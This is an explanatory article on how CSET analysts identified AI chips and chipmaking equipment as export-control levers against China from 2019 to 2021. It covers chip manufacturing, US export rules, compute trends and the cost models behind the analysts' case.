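# How AI Chips and Chipmaking Tools Were Identified as Policy Levers in 2020, and What Followed

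## Background: AI chips, how they are made, and export controls before 2020

Export controls on AI chips are government restrictions on foreign sales of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems, and of the machines and software needed to make those processors. The United States has applied broad controls of this kind to China since October 2022, and much of the reasoning for them had been published by then. Between December 2019 and January 2021, a small group of analysts, most of them at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that advanced AI depends on chips that only a few firms in the United States and allied countries can make. Those firms depend on a few toolmakers in the same group of countries, and the analysts thought governments could use this dependence to constrain China.

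### Training, inference and the chips for both

Most recent AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Using one involves two steps, training and inference. In training, developers run data through the network and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. In inference, they run the trained network on something new, such as a photograph to label or a question to answer. Both steps consist mostly of an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which do not depend on one another's results.

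An ordinary central processing unit (CPU) suits varied work done largely in sequence. An AI chip is less flexible, but it performs many calculations at once and uses less precise numbers, so each calculation needs fewer transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing), as Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained in CSET's April 2020 report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*. It also keeps data near the circuits that use it, in some designs by storing the whole algorithm on the chip. Khan and Mann estimated that these features make AI chips tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs for both training and inference.

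*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) counted three types of processor as AI chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, did most training. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after purchase, were used mainly for inference. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), custom chips for a narrow task, could do either. Later lists tend to omit FPGAs. For example, *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covers only GPUs and ASICs.

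Developers use thousands of these chips at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on an estimated 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and reportedly used 25,000 of the later A100 chips for GPT-4 in 2023. "Computing power", or "compute", means the total amount of calculation that such a collection of chips can do.

### From design to packaged chip

Nvidia, for example, is an American firm that designs GPUs but owns no factory. Its engineers first specify what a chip must do, then work out the logic, then turn the logic into a physical layout, testing the design at each stage. Until the 1970s, engineers drew layouts by hand. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so they now rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. In 2020 the leading EDA suppliers were two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. Many designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, especially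 from Arm, a British firm then under Japanese ownership. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and the finished design is suited to only one factory's manufacturing process.

A chip factory is a fab, and a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs is a foundry. Nvidia sends its files to the leading foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). There the work starts from a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across; the top suppliers were Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan. The fab then builds up the circuit in layers, sometimes dozens of them. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, described the cycle for one layer and the firms that led in the equipment for it:

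1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Applied Materials (United States) led in most types.
2. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Tokyo Electron (Japan) led in the machines, and Japanese firms such as JSR in the chemical.
3. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the resist dissolves where the light has struck it. ASML (Netherlands) led.
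4. An etching tool carves the exposed pattern into the film. Lam Research (United States) and Tokyo Electron were the main suppliers. For some layers the fab instead uses an ion implanter to embed atoms that change the silicon's electrical properties.
5. Other tools clean the wafer and polish it flat for the next layer, while inspection equipment, chiefly from KLA (United States), looks for defects.

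The finished wafer holds dozens of chips or more. In the last stage, packaging, a plant cuts them apart, tests them and encases them with connections to the outside. ASE of Taiwan was the largest contractor for ordinary packaging. AI chips need more elaborate packaging, because a fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly. TSMC therefore mounts the GPU next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of the common memory chip DRAM, in which Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States led. Khan and colleagues ranked packaging as the stage with the lowest barriers to entry. They also observed that the links between processor and memory were increasingly limiting performance, an observation that has held up better for AI chips than the ranking.

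By their account, a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. A firm that is skilled at one stage still depends on others for the rest. For example, the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei had designed a training chip, the Ascend 910, that Khan and colleagues judged competitive with the leading products. But TSMC manufactured it, the design included licensed Arm technology, and Chinese designers generally used American software.

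The analysts called such a dependence a "chokepoint," meaning an input that advanced chips require, few suppliers provide, and the target country cannot soon replace. Most of the chokepoints they named were in chipmaking equipment.

### Nodes and the two kinds of advanced lithography

The industry groups its manufacturing technology into generations, called nodes, and names each in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means denser and more efficient transistors. Each new node roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Firms introduced 7 nm chips in 2018 and 5 nm chips in 2020. These numbers are labels, and firms use them differently. Intel's 10 nm chips had specifications comparable to TSMC's 7 nm chips. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) simplifies this by describing transistors that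 measure 5 nanometres.

"Leading-edge" means at or near the newest node. In December 2019, Khan put leading AI chips at 16 nm and smaller. By then, China's most advanced chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was making 14 nm chips in small volumes.

Lithography largely determines which nodes a fab can reach, since it draws the pattern that the other tools follow. Shorter wavelengths of light produce finer patterns. Immersion lithography (argon fluoride or ArF immersion) uses 193 nm light and puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In 2020 fabs used it mainly for nodes from 45 down to 7 nm, and for the finest patterns they had to expose the same layer several times. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan sold immersion machines.

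Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which avoids many of the repeated steps that longer wavelengths require. The 2020 papers treated it as necessary for mass production at 5 nm and below. ASML was the only supplier, and each machine cost more than $100 million. Khan and colleagues cited a description of one machine as having 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing.

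### How a US export control works

The legal basis for U.S. export controls on "dual-use" items is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018. Dual-use items are goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the Act has no expiry date, unlike the statutes before it. It defines "export" broadly, so an American firm that shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in California has exported that code.

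Under the Act's statement of policy, in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter, the government may use controls only after fully considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. According to the statement, controls are most effective when several countries apply them together, and generally less effective when one country alone restricts goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere.

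The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the export control system. Its main instrument is the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical properties. The bureau bases most of it on a list that 42 countries draw up together in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary association. An exporter must apply for a licence if a product meets a description on the Commerce Control List and that entry applies to the destination country. Officials decided applications for China case by case and usually approved them, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020). A decision took four to five weeks on average from 2014 to 2018 and nearly seven weeks in 2019.

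Much depended on the wording of entries. The lithography entry covered machines able to print features of 45 nm or less, and a technical note defined that ability by a formula: the wavelength of the light, times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in). For the best immersion machines this gives

193 nm × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm,

which is above the limit. A machine that could help make 7 nm chips therefore needed no licence under this entry, while EUV machines, with their 13.5 nm light, plainly did. Khan had not yet drawn this distinction in December 2019. By April 2020 Khan and Flynn were calling it a loophole and wanted governments to close it.

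The controls on chips had even wider gaps. According to Khan's October 2020 tally, the list covered exports of FPGAs to China, but not GPUs (the main chips for training AI) or design software. It was unclear whether the list covered AI ASICs. It had included an entry for "neural network integrated circuits" since at least 2003, but Khan thought officials probably did not read that entry as covering modern AI chips.

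Under a presumption of denial, which is much stricter than case-by-case review, officials refuse a license application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. In 2020 they applied this policy mostly to particular buyers and uses, which they targeted with two other policy tools.

The first is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified goods. In many cases the requirement covers all goods under the bureau's jurisdiction. The list included roughly 180 Chinese names in 2020. In 2018 the bureau added Fujian Jinhua, a memory chipmaker accused of stealing trade secrets from Micron, while the firm was installing equipment in a new $6 billion plant. Staff from Applied Materials left the same day, engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed, and the plant stopped work in 2019.

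It could also backfire. In 2015 the bureau listed several Chinese supercomputing centres, which cut off their supply of Intel processors. The centres turned to a Chinese design and used it to build Sunway TaihuLight, the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. Economists call replacing foreign goods with domestic ones import substitution, and here the control itself prompted it. The supercomputing centres had to replace a processor, which Chinese engineers could already design, whereas Fujian Jinhua had to replace a whole set of foreign machines and the people who could run them. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but this difference fits the analysts' later preference for restricting equipment.

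The second instrument is a general rule about end uses and end users, which applies whether or not an organisation is on a list. In Khan and Flynn's examples, a ban on selling chips to the Chinese military is an end-user control, and a ban on selling chips to anyone in China who will put them in weapons is an end-use control. (Khan also counted the Entity List as an end-user control.) In 2020 the bureau extended its military-use rules to civilian firms that support the military, with a presumption of denial. That September it told American toolmakers that they needed licences to supply SMIC. Even these wider rules probably did not cover GPUs. A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

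### Washington and Beijing before the first paper

The 2018 Act also ordered the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Officials had to weigh how far other countries had developed each technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

The first public step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a notice of 19 November 2018. The bureau imposed no controls in it, but requested comments on 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics, and on how to tell which technologies within them mattered. One category was AI, with eleven examples that included neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets". The list therefore included both algorithms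 that anyone could download and hardware that only a few firms could make. After requests for more time, the bureau extended the deadline for comments to 10 January 2019. The government had thus formally raised, but not settled, the question of which part of AI it could usefully control when CSET's analysts took it up.

Meanwhile, China was spending heavily to end its reliance on foreign chips. Khan and Flynn reported that the government planned to invest $150 billion in the industry over ten years, in line with its industrial programme Made in China 2025 and an aim of chip independence by 2030. This figure is intended investment, not a budget approved as a whole. It combines two rounds of a national investment fund, together worth more than $50 billion, with a larger and less certain amount from provincial and city funds.

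How China divided its chip subsidies mattered at least as much as the total. One state fund had spent its first $12.7 billion by 2017, with 65 percent going to fabs and only 8 percent, about $1 billion, to chipmaking equipment and materials. China was paying for factories that it would fill with imported machines. National-level subsidies had reached $18.8 billion by 2018, less than the $34 billion that TSMC alone was then investing in new fabs.

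### The CSET papers

CSET's analysts, several of whom worked together repeatedly, set out their case in instalments:

- December 2019: Khan, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*, a five-page first statement that names lithography as the main chokepoint.
- February 2020: Carrick Flynn, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET brief on which AI-related controls would be useful.
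- February 2020: Andrew Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues, a CSET paper on working with allies to shape the course of AI.
- April 2020: Khan and Mann, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, the technical case that AI needs leading-edge chips.
- April 2020: CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short version of Khan and Mann's report for policymakers.
- April 2020: Khan and Flynn, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, the whole argument in brief, from the Brookings Institution.
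- August 2020: Ben Buchanan, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, on computing power, algorithms and data as the three inputs to AI.
- October 2020: Khan, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a survey of the controls then in force.
- January 2021: Khan and colleagues, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a map of who makes what.
- January 2021: Khan, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the policy recommendations that go with the map.

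Khan wrote or co-wrote most of these sources, and several draw on the same commercial database of the world's fabs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

### The argument in five links

Khan did not present this use of supply chains as new. The December 2019 paper cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who had used the term "weaponized interdependence" that year for a state's power to cut rivals off from networks whose central points it controls. The CSET papers extended the idea to AI. Their argument has five steps, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

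1. **Advanced AI needs much computing power.** If developers could get the same results with far less calculation, hardware would give little leverage.
2. **That computing power needs leading-edge AI chips.** Older or general-purpose chips can do the same sums, so the claim is about cost and time: the analysts held that the extra expense and delay would put frontier AI out of practical reach.
3. **Few firms make the chips and the tools.** These firms also have to be in countries willing to act together, which in 2020 meant chiefly the United States, Taiwan and South Korea for the chips, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands for the tools.
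4. **China cannot replace them soon.** This is a forecast. Khan expected China to rely on American and allied equipment for at least another decade, and called that analysis preliminary.
5. **The governments concerned can restrict them.** They need the legal power, the agreement of their allies and a willingness to bear the cost. They also have to choose what to withhold, and here Khan and Flynn proposed to deny China the tools while still selling it chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to produce their own.

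## Choosing which input to AI to control

The Commerce Department's 2018 notice listed both neural networks and AI chipsets as technologies the government might restrict. Developers need software, data and computing power to build an AI system. The result is a trained model, a file of numbers that someone can copy like any other file. Officials could in principle require licences for the model or any of the inputs. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reports 245 responses to the notice. Many of the researchers and companies who replied opposed new controls because they expected them to hinder the exchange of ideas and put American firms at a disadvantage.

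CSET replied on 10 January 2019, the last day for comments and eleven months before Khan's first paper. In the letter, CSET's director, Jason Matheny (2019), favoured controls on chipmaking equipment over controls on anything else.

Matheny expected controls on software to harm American research, drive away foreign talent and strain the government's relations with AI firms. They were also unlikely to stop software from spreading, since it is easy to steal and hard to define in law. Officials would have to specify which algorithms, architectures, datasets and trained weights (the numbers a network learns) they wanted to control, which Matheny thought impractical. If the rule were vague, careful researchers would share less than the law allowed, while reckless ones would exploit the ambiguity. Chip designs would be little easier to control, because they are easy to steal and many people have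 the skill to use them. Officials could target chips themselves, but Matheny feared that a ban would push China to make its own, as it had for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, so the remaining option was to control chipmaking equipment.

Matheny took the equipment makers' market shares from a 2016 government report because CSET had not yet published its own research on the supply chain. The later papers therefore gave detailed support to a conclusion CSET had already reached. They were not an open comparison of all the inputs, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

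Researchers linked to Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI took a similar view of the inputs that August. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, set two conditions for an effective control. The countries imposing it must supply so much of the product that buyers cannot easily go elsewhere, and the product must be something officials can stop, which is easier if it is large and leaves through a few ports. They thought most components of AI failed at least one condition, and named the equipment and expertise for making AI chips as a notable exception. They were much cooler than CSET about export controls in general, and preferred to spend effort on education and immigration. (They also thanked Flynn for comments, so the agreement is not fully independent.)

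### Carrick Flynn's comparison of the options

Carrick Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, turned the letter's reasoning into a fuller comparison.

| Possible target | Flynn's judgement in February 2020 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms, most datasets | Leave alone: controls would probably fail and would harm American firms |
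| Application-specific software, trained algorithms, militarily sensitive data | Worth controlling, but existing rules already cover them |
| AI chips | Restrict particular uses and users only, for now |
| Chipmaking equipment | Control strictly |

General-purpose software includes libraries such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, which programmers use to build AI systems. Flynn compared such a library to a "machinist shop" that makes specialised tools. The methods inside it were public, and some were decades old. More importantly, the owners wanted the software to spread. A company that gives away its library gets free work from outside programmers, trains its future employees at no cost, and can sell products that go with it, as Google does with chips designed for TensorFlow. Unlike a firm trying to protect sales of expensive software from piracy, Google has no reason to pursue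 people who download TensorFlow, so officials would have to enforce any restrictions without its help.

Like Matheny, Flynn expected such a rule to do damage at home. American programmers share code over the same internet as everyone else, so an export control would make it hard for them to share it with each other. Sharing controlled code with a foreign colleague counts as an export too, and more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, so companies might have to keep many of their own staff away from it. Flynn also worried about goodwill, because Google had recently withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and researchers had protested when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Flynn did not estimate how many researchers would leave or how much investment companies would lose. The stronger argument for leaving this software alone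 is the first one, that the control would not have worked.

By contrast, a company that has spent heavily on application-specific software for one customer or task has an incentive to prevent copying, because it makes its money by selling that software. Flynn's example was Palantir, an American data-analysis firm that charged many thousands of dollars per user. Export controls also already applied to some of these products. The Commerce Control List covered software "specially designed" for controlled goods, and its crime-control entries could apply to surveillance tools. A separate munitions list covered military data. Flynn thought officials could extend these rules by restricting particular uses and users, though enforcement would still be difficult.

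This division depended on Flynn's claim that a trained system could serve only a single, narrow purpose. Within months, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, which could translate, correct grammar and write stories. Such a model fits neither of Flynn's software categories, because it is as general as a software library but expensive to train, and its developer may keep the weights private, as Palantir does with its code.

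Governments later tried to control such models directly. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export some model weights as well as chips (Freethink, *Governing AGI*). In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the AI company Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline the day it received the order (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

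The order shows that a government can quickly cut off a model that people reach only through its developer's servers, which is an exception to the 2019 view of software. But Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone instead of sorting users by nationality, so the order was blunt in practice. Such an order also would not stop people from using a model whose weights they have already downloaded.

Flynn followed Matheny on equipment. Chipmaking machines were fairly easy to define and track, and hard to copy or steal. ASML made only a few dozen of its most advanced lithography machines a year and could not keep up with orders. Flynn advised restricting equipment before chips, to avoid prompting import substitution.

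Chinese fabs' response to loose controls on equipment is a poor guide to how they would respond to strict ones. Flynn observed that existing controls had prompted little import substitution, and attributed this to the difficulty of making the machines. But by Flynn's own account, officials usually granted licences for tools a generation or two behind the newest, so the fabs had little reason to replace machines they could still buy.

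### The control on satellite-image software

The government's first new control on AI went to software instead. On 6 January 2020, a month before Flynn's brief appeared, the Commerce Department began to require licences for a type of program that finds objects in satellite and aerial images. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applied to exports to every country except Canada. To fall under the rule, a program had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a type of network widely used for images) on such pictures, and do all of the following:

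1. give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
2. adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

The bureau used a temporary classification that lasts one year unless officials renew it, and planned to ask the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the same control. A year later it extended the classification to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021).

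The software rule was narrow, but it still ran into the problem of definition that Matheny had described. In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, Dave Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity, objected that the rule's first three features describe almost any machine-learning project on images. The same code might sort medical scans, and then the rule would not apply. Aitel also doubted that a control could achieve much when similar tools were already public. The rule also lacked a numerical threshold, which Aitel thought a good control should have so that an exporter knows, for example, that a 15 nm chip is allowed and a 7 nm chip is not.

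Hardware makes such numbers possible, although they can still be the wrong ones, as the loophole for immersion machines showed.

Software controls also had a discouraging precedent. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members to control "intrusion software", which people use to break into computers. When the United States tried to apply the control, industry opposition forced it to withdraw its proposal, and in 2017 it negotiated a narrower version with many more exemptions. Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, told this history as a warning about emerging technologies in general. They considered six ways to control AI-related transfers, including controls on computing hardware, and concluded that adding AI technologies to control lists would probably be ineffective in most situations, particularly where the motive was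 economic competition. They preferred measures such as outreach to companies and better enforcement of existing catch-all rules. Specialists in 2020 therefore did not all agree on controlling hardware.

### Why hardware looked easier to control

Across these papers, hardware appealed as a target for control because it is physical, countable, expensive and made by few producers. Software does badly on all four criteria, though for somewhat different reasons.

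Exports of chipmaking machines are easier to control than exports of software. A machine must be physically shipped and can be in only one fab at a time, while software can be copied and sent over the internet. Leung and colleagues pointed to encryption programs, which spread around the world despite American export controls.

Hardware is also much easier to measure. Officials can count machines and chips, and researchers can estimate how many calculations went into training a system. In 2018, OpenAI called computing power "unusually quantifiable", in contrast to data and algorithmic innovation. Officials would learn very little from counting algorithms, since one good idea can matter more than a hundred others.

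The cost of an input matters here only if a second user has to pay it again. Matheny put the equipment for one foundry at more than $10 billion, and a country that wants a second foundry must spend that much again. A program or a trained model can also be very expensive to create, but someone who steals it pays almost nothing for the copy.

According to Flynn's figures, firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had about 94 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. No small group of countries had similar control over AI methods, which universities and companies in many places were developing and publishing.

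Chips meet these criteria less well than the machines that make them. Flynn argued that chipmaking equipment would be hard to transfer illicitly because it was rare, large and valuable. AI chips are also valuable, but they are small, and developers buy them by the thousand.

### The AI triad and the growth of training computation

Ben Buchanan, another CSET analyst, wrote the best-known comparison of AI's inputs, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which CSET published in August 2020. It summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided AI into these three parts, and Buchanan proposed the division as a framework for policy.

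Buchanan used GPT-3 as the example. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word. Then they ran it on hardware that performed about 3 × 10²³ calculations, equivalent to 3,640 quadrillion per second for a full day. Buchanan argued that the data and algorithm would have been useless without this computing power.

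In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (Foreign Affairs, republished in Majalla), Buchanan argued that computing power was the input to AI that policymakers most neglected and the one where the United States and its allies had the clearest advantage. He wrote that China had plenty of data and had made notable progress in algorithms, but lagged in making chips. Buchanan later joined the Biden administration, and recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that officials had arrived already convinced of the importance of computing power.

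Much of the urgency came from an estimate in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000 times. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. Buchanan illustrated the growth by noting that a phone battery that lasted a day in 2012 would, at the same rate of improvement, have lasted more than 800 years by 2018.

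Researchers who later applied the same methods to the longer period from 2012 to 2022 found slower growth, with use of computing power doubling about every 5.7 months rather than every 3.4. That is growth of about 4.3 times a year instead of about 11.5. CSET itself came to describe the faster trend as unsustainable, given the cost and supply of hardware. The correction weakens the 2018 forecast more than it weakens the case for hardware as a lever. Even at the slower rate, developers' use of computing power was growing about three times as fast each year as Moore's law alone would allow, so they had to buy more chips or better-suited ones.

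### Can better algorithms replace hardware?

The triad establishes that a developer needs some of each input, but not how much. The most serious objection to controlling hardware is that better algorithms can reduce how much of it a developer needs. If researchers find an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the calculation, a country with a tenth of the chips can get that result too. If they publish the algorithm, the country can use it for free.

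The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability is falling quickly, though the exact rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of a 3- to 60-fold drop each year. The paper treats this as a threat to any policy based on computing power, because such policies would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

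As a rough illustration, suppose one laboratory has ten times as much computing power as another, and neither buys more. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the smaller laboratory can match the larger one's present result in about 2.1 years, since 3^2.1 ≈ 10. If efficiency improves sixtyfold each year, the smaller laboratory needs less than seven months.

But the larger laboratory can use the better algorithms as well. We can write the effective computation available to a laboratory as

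effective computation = hardware × algorithmic efficiency.

If both laboratories have the same algorithms, the second factor is equal for both and the ratio between them stays at ten to one. Efficiency gains therefore defeat a policy meant to permanently deny a rival a particular ability, but do much less harm to one meant to keep the rival behind. The 2020 papers were mostly about keeping a lead, though a lead in computation is useful only while extra computation keeps producing better systems.

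There is some evidence that efficiency gains favour whoever has more hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language-model designs with newer ones at different scales. In a small training run of 10¹⁵ calculations, all the tested innovations together cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.9. Extrapolated to a 2023-sized run of 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone cut it by a factor of 352. LSTMs are an older design that processes text word by word, and transformers are the design behind most current language models. So a laboratory confined to small runs would have gained far less from the transformer than a large one. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the larger one is an extrapolation and the two runs differ in size by a factor of 13 million, far more than the tenfold gap in the example above.

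Other advances help at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts innovations by whether their benefits depend on large amounts of computing power. The benefits of the transformer and of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, do depend on it. But layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, helps even on very limited hardware, as does FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the transformer by moving less data in and out of memory. Developers under export controls have a strong incentive to look for improvements that don't require large amounts of computing power, and could keep finding them.

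Finding more efficient algorithms also takes hardware, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency is growing about threefold a year and notes that restricting computing power may slow that growth. Some innovations require training large models, and others, such as better ways to divide work among chips, require many GPUs for testing. A restriction would slow only the innovations that need this much hardware, and only at laboratories that have to discover them for themselves. Once a well-equipped laboratory publishes its result, a laboratory with fewer chips can skip most of the experiments.

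## Showing that advanced AI needs leading-edge chips

Restricting a country's access to leading-edge chips limits its AI only if doing the same work on older chips would be too expensive. Khan and Mann argued in April 2020 that it would be, using a model of the cost of making and running equivalent chips at nodes from 90 nm to 5 nm.

In the short version of its report, CSET reported that AI chips were 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than ordinary processors for training. It also reported that chips made at 16 nm or smaller were at least 10 times more cost-effective than similar chips made with old technology, over a typical life of three years. Multiplied together, the gains from specialisation and manufacturing give an advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. CSET compared a thousandfold gain in efficiency to 26 years of improvement in CPUs, or about ten doublings at 2.6 years each.

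The combined figure is a poor guide to what an export control can achieve because it compares a new AI chip with an old CPU. A country that can design AI chips has no reason to train on old CPUs, and China could design them. In January 2021, Khan put China's design capability at 7 nm and its manufacturing capability at 14 nm. The argument for restricting chipmaking equipment therefore depends on the manufacturing ratio alone.

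### How the cost model works

Khan and Mann started from a real GPU, Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which TSMC made at 16 nm with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm² of silicon. They then imagined a chip of the same area made at 5 nm, where 90.7 billion transistors would fit. 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), an article from a Chinese technology site, sets out the calculation:

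1. A 5 nm wafer costs about $17,000 and yields 71.4 chips on average, so the foundry charges $238 per chip.
2. Design adds $108 per chip.
3. Packaging and testing add $80, for a total production cost of $426.

The model adds the electricity the chip uses over its life, then repeats the calculation for older nodes. Every hypothetical chip has the same 90.7 billion transistors, on the assumption that equal numbers of transistors do roughly equal work. This makes the older chips too large to print. At the P100's density, 90.7 billion transistors would cover about 3,600 mm², while the largest chip a lithography machine can print is around 830 mm², so the model's 16 nm "chip" represents about six P100s.

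TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the foundry prices for the newer nodes:

| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip of 90.7 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16 nm wafer, but it holds about six times as many of these chips, so each is 28 percent cheaper. Moving from 7 nm to 5 nm does not lower the cost per chip.

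Manufacturing costs this similar cannot produce a tenfold gap, so most of the gap must come from electricity. Larger transistors use more power for the same work. Khan later estimated that chips just outside a 16 nm limit cost five times as much as 5 nm chips. A 5 nm chip costs $426 to produce, so a rough lower bound for the older chip's total cost, including electricity, is $2,130. If the older chip cost twice as much to produce ($852), its owner would still spend at least $1,278 on electricity.

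### A $10 million job on older chips

In January 2021, Khan published ratios for several nodes to help governments decide where to set an export limit. Each ratio compares 5 nm chips with the chips a buyer could still get if governments withheld all those at or below the limit. The last column applies the ratios to a computing job that costs $10 million on 5 nm chips.

| Governments withhold | Cost of the remaining chips, relative to 5 nm | Cost of the job |
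|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | Less than $20 million |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $50 million |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $130 million |
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $250 million |

In the table, a country limited to chips just behind 16 nm pays five times as much as it would with 5 nm chips. The ratio reaches the summary's "at least 10 times" only with older technology. The 5 nm chips used as the baseline were just entering mass production in 2020, while CSET's definition of "state-of-the-art" included everything from 16 nm down.

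Someone with enough money can pay these cost penalties. CSET went further and described work at the frontier without state-of-the-art AI chips as "virtually impossible". That might be true for a company with a fixed budget and competitors who pay a fifth as much, but it is harder to believe of a government. CSET put the cost of training DeepMind's leading systems at between $5 million and $100 million, so even a 25-fold penalty would have raised the cost of the most expensive one to $2.5 billion. A military or intelligence agency that badly wanted one such system could find that much.

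The agency pays the extra cost of training once, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public pays extra every time someone asks a question, and it has to recover that money from its customers or the state. An expensive chip is therefore a bigger obstacle to wide commercial use than to a single important project.

Developers have since shown that they will pay far more for computing power than they did in 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems was growing by a factor of 1.9 each year. At that rate, the cost grows fivefold in about two and a half years and 25-fold in five. But this growth also makes the penalty harder to bear, because the penalty now multiplies a much larger bill. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful system in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware, and a fivefold penalty would raise that to $35 billion.

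In practice, buyers have also accepted less computing performance for their money. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and reduced its performance to comply with American rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the H20 delivered about a third as much computing performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips sold at the same time. Customers still spent about $18.5 billion on it between the start of 2024 and September 2025, in 2025 dollars. They may have given up less than the ratio suggests, since Epoch AI's measure leaves out memory. And because the H20 is a modern chip with deliberate limits, its sales are not evidence about the model's estimates for older nodes.

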